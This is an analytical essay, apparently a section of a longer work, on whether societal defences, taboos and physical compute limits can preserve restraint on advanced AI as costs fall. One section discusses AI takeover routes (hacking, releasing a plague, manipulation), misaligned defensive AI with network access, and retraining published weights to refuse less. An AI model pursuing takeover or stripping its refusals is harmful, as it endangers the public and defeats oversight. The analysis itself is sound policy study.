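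## The view that defences should replace restraint as capability spreads

If restraint is only temporary, something else has to provide protection when it ends. Supporters of a pause mostly hope aligned AI will do this. Others expect dangerous capabilities to reach almost everyone whatever governments do, and want to use the available time to secure software, develop vaccines and plan for emergencies. They argue that a well-prepared society could contain the damage from one reckless builder and so avoid a disaster.

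### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. The most advanced systems at any given time need huge computing clusters, which governments can find. But a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, needs less hardware every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

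Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies rework their security, get the newest models built into common defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She is not an expert in computer security or biology and offers these only as examples.

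The length of the buffer depends heavily on whether anyone publishes the model's weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about two to six months. If nobody released, leaked or imitated a model that cost $100 million to train, it might take four to seven years before individuals could train its equal for $10,000. A hospital could replace most of its vulnerable equipment in six years but very little in four months. Toner therefore supports keeping new frontier models private for a while and testing early for dangerous abilities, so that preparations can start sooner. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive at once amid very fast progress.

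Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Societies can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. With cyberattacks, this could mean deterring the attacker, blocking the intrusion or restoring data from backups. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also prevents beneficial uses.

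The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could make it fail, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other protections. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs to expose flaws. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than a human could, and anyone can download one. Defenders adopted them too and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools improved security.

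The precedent shows that a powerful tool for finding flaws does not have to favour attackers for ever. But a fuzzer cannot plan and carry out a whole intrusion, as models have now done in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites for a time. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites motor vehicles as another technology to which societies adapted, but they did so by learning from many separate crashes. Nobody could learn that way from an attack that killed much of the population the first time.

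Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislators and companies to act, whereas a president alone can restrict a few AI companies. This difficulty also counts against their own proposal, since dangerous capabilities will reach attackers before the defences are ready if governments are too slow to strengthen schools and hospitals.

### Building protective technology first

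Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He points out that this makes sense even if humanity will eventually develop every possible technology, because the order of arrival matters. A vaccine is much more useful if it exists before the disease. If the disease comes first, a shorter wait for the vaccine leaves people exposed for less time.

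Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds that defences should not give central authorities more power. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", meaning faster progress on protective technologies that meet this condition. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attacking is easy, in his view, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and then rules permanently. He hopes such technologies will avoid both disaster and the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

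Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later, so he calls limits on hardware "temporary stopgaps". He would still build such a limit into industrial AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies signed a fresh authorisation every week. By withholding their signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner a reason to secure their equipment.

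Protective technology can make conflict more likely, however. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles, which might make a country feel safe enough to strike first. The post concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention, though it makes a partial exception for biotechnology. An air filter doesn't threaten anyone, but AI for cyberdefence is closer to the missile case, because a model that finds flaws in order to fix them can also find flaws to exploit.

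### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Defenders would have an advantage if the companies with the best AI were always on their side and well ahead of attackers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a lead could last. They write a model's performance as

performance = f(investment)

where f improves over time as chips and methods improve. More people can then reach any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. But anyone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better program than before. This is the performance effect. The largest investors therefore tend to meet each new danger first, and could use their stronger models to fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

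Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead eventually stops mattering much. They start from a published relationship between a model's loss and its training compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the compute, adjusted for better methods. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 per cent of the loss that remains above 1.7, so the same proportional increase in compute achieves less and less. They compare a small developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). These assumptions give the following results:

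| Years from the start | Leader's spending on a run | Leader's advantage in loss | Years until a $1,000 run matches the leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14.0 |

The leader's advantage in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though its spending keeps growing rapidly. But the small developer takes longer and longer to catch up. The two papers are therefore compatible. Leaders could reach a dangerous capability many years before anyone can reproduce it for $1,000, which would give them a long adaptation buffer. By the time attackers have that capability, though, the leaders' models might be only slightly better than the attackers', so defenders should use the years of warning and not count on superior AI later.

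Both calculations assume at first that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues recognise that published weights can reduce a buffer of years to months. Volunteers may also pool their hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe startups that trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models performed worse than others of similar size.

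How much the leaders' remaining advantage matters depends on what a small difference in loss means in practice. On tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, followers catch up and the difference stops mattering. In a contest, however, a slight edge can repeatedly decide the outcome. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their result may not hold in such contests, or for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves. Those exceptions cover much of current AI. OpenAI's o1, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning and far outperformed GPT-4o on mathematics and coding.

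Their evidence from actual models is also mixed. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, cheap models had nearly caught up with the best ones by 2025, but a comparison based on model size suggested a constant or growing gap. Exams have a maximum score, so some convergence is inevitable. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the models became equally good, leaders could still run far more copies.

### Whether more effort helps attackers or defenders

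Better AI lets both attackers and defenders do more, and the usual term for which side gains is the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that people use the term for several things, including the cost of attacking, the damage done and the incentive to attack. In the simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growth in both sides' investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

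Software shows how it can happen. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance q of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw they find. The attacker can then use only those that they found and the defender missed:

usable flaws = 100 × q × (1 − q)

If q is 10 per cent, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. The number rises to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to 9 at 90 per cent and about 1 at 99 per cent. According to the War on the Rocks account of the theory, the defender eventually finds every flaw that can be found. A software company can also write a patch once and send it to every user at almost no cost.

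Patches protect only the organisations that install them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable result assumes companies invest in defence. For an organisation that never installs patches, the number of usable flaws is 100 × q, which rises as AI improves. The same progress that protects a well-run bank could therefore leave a hospital that doesn't install patches more exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful hacking model so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the project important but insufficient. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but developers keep adding new code, which can contain new ones.

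Defence against an engineered disease has to reach people and buildings one by one. If each infected person would normally infect R others, and a share s of the population takes precautions that work perfectly, an outbreak shrinks when

R × (1 − s) < 1

To contain a disease with an R of 2.5, more than 60 per cent of people must take precautions. The share rises to more than 80 per cent for an R of 5 and more than 93 per cent for an R of 15. The disease can also persist in communities where few people cooperate.

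Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and about 60 per cent of people wear masks when the alarm sounds and stay at home if they test positive. That would be enough only if R, the average number of people each case infects, had already fallen below 2.5. In Buterin's story, air filters installed in advance do much to lower it. Filters matter because even a quick vaccine may come late. If cases double every four days, they multiply about 16,000-fold in the eight weeks it might take to prepare one. Filters also work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet.

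Better AI would help design vaccines, but factories would still have to make the doses and clinics deliver them. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those stages. DNA companies could screen orders, for example. Screening defends against AI misuse, but it also restricts another technology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for customers so that people do not buy their own synthesis machines. If those machines became cheap and common, screening would become less effective, just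 as compute thresholds do. Still, screening would inconvenience far fewer people than a ban on advanced AI.

### When destruction keeps the advantage

Bostrom accepts that protective technology can help a great deal, but he thinks it cannot solve cases where destruction has the advantage "even at technological maturity", when people have developed nearly every possible technology. Restraint that delays the spread of a capability by ten years is enough if a defence can be built in that time. If no adequate defence is possible, no delay is long enough, and safety depends on keeping the technology out of dangerous hands or on people choosing not to use it.

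Nuclear weapons may already be a case where defences cannot replace restraint. After eight decades, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and the world has relied on scarce materials and fear of retaliation instead. Neither would protect anyone from an untraceable attacker with a cheap weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples from computer security concern attacks that society could survive many times while it improved its defences, so they do not settle whether defences would be enough against weapons this destructive.

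A nearly perfect defence may also become inadequate as more people gain the ability to attack. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of stopping all of a hundred independent ones is only 37 per cent. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much damage one successful attack does. Society could recover from a hundred companies being hacked, but it might not recover from a single sufficiently lethal pandemic. The case for relying on defence is therefore much stronger for most cyberattacks than for engineered disease.

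### When the AI itself is the danger

Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Buterin is more hopeful. He says an AI might take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and he would prepare for each with defences in computing, biology and public information. Bernardi and colleagues also include loss of control to AI among the problems that society could adapt to.

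Such defences would make takeover harder, and might be enough against a system only slightly more capable than its opponents. They offer less protection against a superintelligence, which might find a method that nobody had prepared for. Defenders would want advanced AI of their own, but if advanced models are hard to control, theirs may be unreliable too. Pilz and colleagues point out that to defend sensitive networks effectively, AI may need direct access to them and permission to act without human approval. A misaligned system would then already have the access it needed to do harm.

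Some protections do not require trust in the AI that helped create them. Buterin recommends formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a precise specification. A simple program can check the proof regardless of who or what wrote it. An air filter designed by AI is also easy to test. But nobody can write a precise specification for sound political advice, or for deciding which parts of a power grid to shut down during an attack.

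Amodei hopes that carefully built AI will defend people against carelessly built AI. If the danger is loss of control, that defence cannot replace restraint until alignment is solved and the defenders have AI they can trust. Pilz and colleagues consider a leading company that correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it. As costs keep falling, a less careful developer can eventually build the same thing. They think the leading companies could pause together while few others have the capability, but that a long pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and might still fail.

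## The view that taboos and internalized norms can outlast falling costs

Cheap hardware lets a careless developer build a forbidden system, but the developer also has to want to build it. Some people hope that building superintelligence could become something hardly anyone considers. Kitchen knives are cheap and can kill, yet most owners never think of using them that way, and fear of prison is only part of the reason. But murders still happen, so a norm of ordinary strength would not be enough if a single builder could cause a catastrophe.

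### How norms restrain without inspectors

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, a "cascade" in which it spreads, and internalisation. People have different motives at each stage. They may obey a spreading norm mainly to protect their reputation, but once they have internalised it, they obey even when nobody could find out.

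Reputation can restrain people who never internalise a norm. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people sometimes punish norm-breakers because they fear being punished themselves for staying silent. A norm enforced this way could persist even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it. Habit can also sustain a norm without such agreement. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who think them more beautiful than modern ones, because it is "not done". Children pick up such habits without hearing any argument for them, so a norm against superintelligence could in principle pass to generations who had never heard of alignment.

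Professions can also write down their norms. Grace suggests that AI researchers and companies agree in advance on precautions for well-defined situations, such as stricter vetting or a pause in one line of inquiry. New employees can learn from such a code what to refuse, and colleagues can cite it to support them. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that machine-learning researchers influence governance partly through where they choose to work. A company that ignored the code might therefore struggle to recruit.

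The psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a much stronger claim in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) He expects job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn the public against the industry. If people came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends and partners, and many would move to fields such as gaming or cybersecurity. Investors would sell their shares. The stigma would spread until chip sellers, cloud companies, banks and caterers refused to serve AI companies. Miller thinks this would make mass government surveillance unnecessary, because ordinary people would watch their colleagues and neighbours and report offenders.

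Neighbours informing on one another is still surveillance, even if no state runs it. Miller's own evidence also suggests that stigma may shrink a field but leave it to the people who care least about disapproval. He writes that researchers in controversial fields such as intelligence research have faced stigma for decades, and that those who remain are unusually stubborn and disagreeable.

### Taboos and calculations of interest

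An actor who calculates will build a system when

B > C + D

where B is the expected benefit, C the capability cost and D everything else the actor expects to lose, such as fines, reputation or control of the system. As C falls towards zero, only D holds the actor back. Somebody with a taboo never makes the comparison, so a lower C changes nothing for them. It does, however, increase the number of people who have to hold the taboo.

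Psychologists have studied something similar, which they call sacred values. *Omission and Compromise* defines these as moral values, not necessarily religious, that people treat as having infinite or transcendent meaning, which rules out trading them for anything else. In an experiment described in *The price of your soul*, participants could ask for between $1 and $100 to sign away each of their stated values, or refuse to sell. Most people refused to sell at least some. The most common responses were to ask for $1 or to refuse, and few people asked for sums near $100, which suggests that a higher limit would have changed little. But the signatures were not binding, and an experiment with a $100 limit is weak evidence of how people would respond to the fortune that advanced AI might bring.

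Indifference to price can also work against restraint. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group, and found signs that they relied less on weighing costs and benefits when a sacred value was at stake. It cites earlier evidence that material rewards and penalties influence such choices less. Somebody who regarded creating superintelligence as a sacred duty would be just as hard to deter.

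Self-interest can sometimes survive low prices too. Grace observes that almost nobody eats sand, because it does them no good. If superintelligence would probably kill its builder, she argues, accurate information might be enough to stop people building it. She illustrates this with a game in which each of two players can build or hold back. Building costs 1 unit. If anybody builds, there is a chance p that both players lose 10 units, and otherwise a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. A lone builder can therefore expect

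10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1 = 9 − 20p

With p at 50 per cent, as in Grace's example, a lone builder loses 1 on average, so neither player wants to build alone. But a player who expects the other to build has an expected loss of 6 from building and 10 from not building, so each does whatever they expect the other to do. With p at 40 per cent, a lone builder gains 1 on average and the restraint fails.

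Making construction free would raise the break-even value of p only from 45 to 50 per cent, so in this game the players' opinion of the danger matters far more than the price. The argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium has the same weakness, because such a moratorium could survive cheap AI but not a widespread belief that alignment was nearly solved. A taboo might survive even that belief, which is a drawback for anyone who wants restraint to end once AI is safe.

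### Grace and Maas on technological choice

Grace argues that slowing a technology is neither radical nor unusual. She lists valuable technologies, such as human cloning, that researchers have developed far more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. Countries with quite different cultures often reached similar policies, sometimes without explicit agreement. She thinks broad condemnation of AI progress would affect many separate decisions, from job choices to national laws, and that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown.

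She thinks people probably cannot avoid AGI permanently, but she notes that public distaste often delays a technology by much more than a year or two. Her argument therefore supports buying time better than it supports a taboo that lasts centuries.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people realise. Dangerous weapons that governments considered and dropped are less well remembered than the ones they built, and some may have left no record. People who do come across such a case often assume that the technology would never have worked. Maas attributes many of these decisions to cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility, but he thinks that in a few cases governments held back because of treaty commitments, their international standing, public pressure or genuine concern about the risks.

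Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. Governments have found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. Many companies compete to develop AI, and they can sell each new model. His cases are good evidence that governments can turn down a promising technology, but few involved moral concern, so they are much weaker evidence of how long a taboo can hold.

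### What the public and researchers think

Most Americans seem to want conditions placed on superintelligence, whereas a taboo would mean rejecting it under any conditions. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 per cent to 21, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17.

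Far fewer people refuse outright. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Seventeen per cent thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40 per cent wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable.

Signatories of the 2025 petition against superintelligence also differ on this. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Moore's objection could grow into a taboo, but Russell's would end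 once the safety measures were good enough.

Later polls are mixed. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The best evidence for a lasting norm is a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. But the proposal defines superintelligence partly by its ability to resist being shut down, so some supporters may object only to AI that people cannot control.

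A lasting norm also needs young people to adopt it. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. People may become more cautious as they age, so the gap does not prove that concern will fade. All these polls cover only Americans, and a taboo would have to hold in China and everywhere else people could build the system.

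AI researchers don't share a taboo either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 of them, in which only 3 per cent named existential risks as the one thing that worried them most. Others may worry about such risks but worry more about something else. Even serious concern need not lead anyone to stop. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

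### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom concludes that changing people's motives would offer "only very partial protection" unless somebody re-engineered human nature worldwide. If one willing person is enough to destroy civilisation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual (the group of people willing to do it) achieves nothing until nobody is left in it. Some technologies might instead require hundreds of willing people, each destroying a city. Nobody knows the number in advance, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

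An example shows why the reduction is so small. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,200 people, and the number needed for a catastrophe is between 1 and 8,200, with each doubling equally likely. Halving the residual to 4,100 helps only if the number needed is above 4,100. The chance of that is

ln 2 / ln 8,200 ≈ 8 per cent

To halve the risk, the residual would have to shrink by about 99 per cent, to roughly 90 people.

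Norms are also weaker when almost everyone would gain by breaking them. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. He finds it plausible that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of them. For somebody earning $40,000, that is under $400 a year. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any saving below 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. Firms that could save more than this by handing decisions to AI would need a much stronger reason to refuse.

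He is more hopeful when few actors can do the damage, because each person or government that changes its mind then removes a large share of the danger. If only two superpowers could strike first, it would help greatly if they regarded each other the way Finland and Sweden do. If a dangerous biological technique initially required a specialised laboratory, screening job applicants more closely could reduce the risk for several years.

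Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent applies to people who want destruction or accept it. A norm could more easily influence people who expect superintelligence to go well, because they care about their careers and what their friends think.

### How many people must cooperate

Norms are much more powerful when a builder needs help. Suppose a willing builder approaches strangers one at a time until k of them have joined or somebody has reported the plan. Each stranger joins with probability w, reports it with probability s, and otherwise declines and keeps quiet. The chance of assembling the team is

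(w / (w + s))^k

If w is 10 per cent and s is 1 per cent, the builder has a 62 per cent chance of finding five recruits but less than a 1 per cent chance of finding fifty. If s rises to 10 per cent, the chance of finding five falls to 3 per cent. A builder who needs no recruits always succeeds, however strongly everyone else disapproves.

This assumes that the authorities act on reports. Where building the system is legal, willing people can answer a job advertisement, so a stigma that most people share would do little to stop a team from forming unless it also put off investors and suppliers. Miller expects stigma and law to reinforce each other, and they probably would for secret projects.

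So a taboo can sustain restraint to the degree that the forbidden act requires a team, a supply chain or social approval. The answer varies a great deal between ways of obtaining advanced AI:

| Act | Whose cooperation it needs | What a taboo could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model today | Skilled staff, investors, chip suppliers and data centres | A great deal |
| Selling access to a forbidden model | Customers, banks and cloud companies | A great deal, if buyers share it |
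| Training an equally capable model for $10,000 with published methods | A hardware shop and perhaps a few helpers | Little |
| Running a copy of published weights | Nobody | Almost nothing, unless the user holds the taboo |

Falling costs weaken a taboo without changing people's values. When training is cheaper, a developer can do without the investors and specialist suppliers who could have refused to help, and published methods make expert colleagues much less necessary. A taboo is most useful before anyone has trained the forbidden system, while there is nothing to copy and the work still requires a large organisation.

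### AI workers that do not share the taboo

AI could soon replace many of the remaining colleagues. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous AI developers, and by late 2026 Amodei was warning that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. If software can do the work of fifty recruits, k falls to zero. The builder then no longer has to persuade anyone or trust them to keep a secret, and the project could continue even if every human researcher resigned on principle.

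Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse such work and report requests for it. In some ways these systems would enforce the norm better than people do, since every copy of a model would refuse alike and none would accept the work because it needed a salary. But a builder who found a way around one copy's refusal could use it on all of them. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to refuse less, as Esvelt's group did for a few hundred dollars.

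Refusal by AI workers would therefore be most reliable while the best models stayed on their developers' servers. A few companies would then decide which research everyone else's AI refused to do, and those companies already use their own models to build more capable ones.

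## Physical and economic limits on how cheap AI can become

Taboos, like most forms of restraint, work best while only a large organisation can build a forbidden system. If costs stopped falling while advanced AI was still too expensive for private individuals, these conditions could last indefinitely. Past trends cannot rule this out, because a price can fall for decades and then level off. In the formula C = F × p, the lower limit could be on p, the price of an operation, which depends on energy and chip costs, or on F, the number of operations that an ability requires.

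### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. For one bit, a single 0 or 1, the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, roughly 240 million times the minimum.

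That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. For this reason, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats such comparisons as only qualitative. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough conversion. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. At ten bits per operation, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times what current chips achieve.

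### Why conventional chips will stop improving sooner

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a much lower ceiling for today's type of chip. They multiplied the energy needed to switch one transistor by the number of transistors that switch in each operation, then added the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about sixteen times the energy, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, roughly 200 times better than an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times better than an H100.

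The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 21 years.

Several practical problems put this ceiling so far below Landauer's limit. A bit stored with only the minimum energy would be unreliable, so a transistor needs ten to a hundred times more. Even a simple multiplier for 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, and the control circuits may add many more. Landauer's limit also assumes idealised, very slow operation, and according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the best logic gates typically release about 100,000 times the minimum heat.

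Wires are an even bigger problem. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance per centimetre (how much charge each centimetre holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007. In theory, transistors could run at 0.036 volts instead of today's 0.7 or so, but they would make so many errors that correcting them would probably cancel out the energy saved. Smaller transistors would allow shorter wires, but Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that miniaturisation will probably stop by the time key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, little more than the width of the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

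Data also has to travel between the processor and its memory. Ho and colleagues report that fetching one bit from memory uses about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains that making a processor calculate faster doesn't help if the data arrives too slowly.

The ceiling on energy efficiency only partly limits how far the price of AI can fall, because electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and the power to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and electricity stayed at the same price, computation would become 11 times cheaper. Adding a 207-fold gain in efficiency, the exact figure in the 2023 estimate, would make it about 2,300 times cheaper. The hypothetical $100 million training run described earlier would then cost about $44,000.

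Chips will never be free, so the real minimum cost is higher. But methods would have to improve only about fourfold to bring $44,000 within an individual's $10,000 budget, and they have been improving by about that much every year or so. Other designs might also exceed the ceiling. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy than the limit allows. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate because building them would require substantially redesigning the chip.

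### The brain as a proof of possibility

Physics gives no comparable formula for the minimum number of operations needed to produce an intelligent system. But the human brain shows that such a system can run on about 20 watts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than AI.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computation would match the brain's abilities. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce those abilities. These suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

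Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit to estimate an upper bound. The brain's twenty watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so if its useful work consists of steps that erase information, it cannot perform many more steps than that. Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10 per cent.

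At 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years of life amount to about 10²⁴ operations. Over the same thirty years, the brain uses

20 watts × 263,000 hours ≈ 5,300 kilowatt-hours

or about $530 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Carlsmith's other figures give very different totals. The last column below shows what the same number of operations would cost on H100s at 2023 prices, including power, if each chip lasted five years and always ran at full speed.

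| Operations per second | Carlsmith's assessment | Operations in 30 years | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 10²² | $2,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 10²⁴ | $200,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 10²⁶ | $20 million |
| 10²¹ | Under 10 per cent chance that more is required | 10³⁰ | $200 billion |

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so real costs might be about three times higher, but the central estimate is still very low. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. At full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in just under two years. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than that. If somebody learned to train AI as efficiently as a brain learns, the treaty's thresholds would be too high even on today's chips.

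Carlsmith says his numbers "should be held lightly" and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. A machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. He mentions a researcher whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. The researcher didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. The comparison also covers only human-level ability. A system far more capable than any person might require many more operations, and no such system exists to measure.

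### What evolution had already done

The main objection to the calculation is that a child is born with a brain whose design evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the figure of 10²⁴ operations does not include that evolutionary search.

Ajeya Cotra considered both quantities in her well-known attempt to forecast AI from such comparisons. Epoch AI explains that her "lifetime anchor" is the number of operations one brain performs as it matures, while her "evolution anchor" is the number performed over the course of evolution since the first neurons. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, and simulating the animals' environments would add more.

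If developers had to repeat all of this computation, advanced AI would be out of reach for everybody. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that conventional chips on Earth could perform at most about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming chips at the 2023 ceiling and 1 per cent of the energy the planet gives off. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would take 500 years.

Developers have not had to repeat evolution's search. Every training run so far has used many orders of magnitude fewer than the 10⁴¹ operations estimated for that search, and the resulting models can already do much of the work that people do with a computer. Evolution searched blindly and was not aiming at intelligence, whereas engineers can choose what to test and can train models on text that people have already written.

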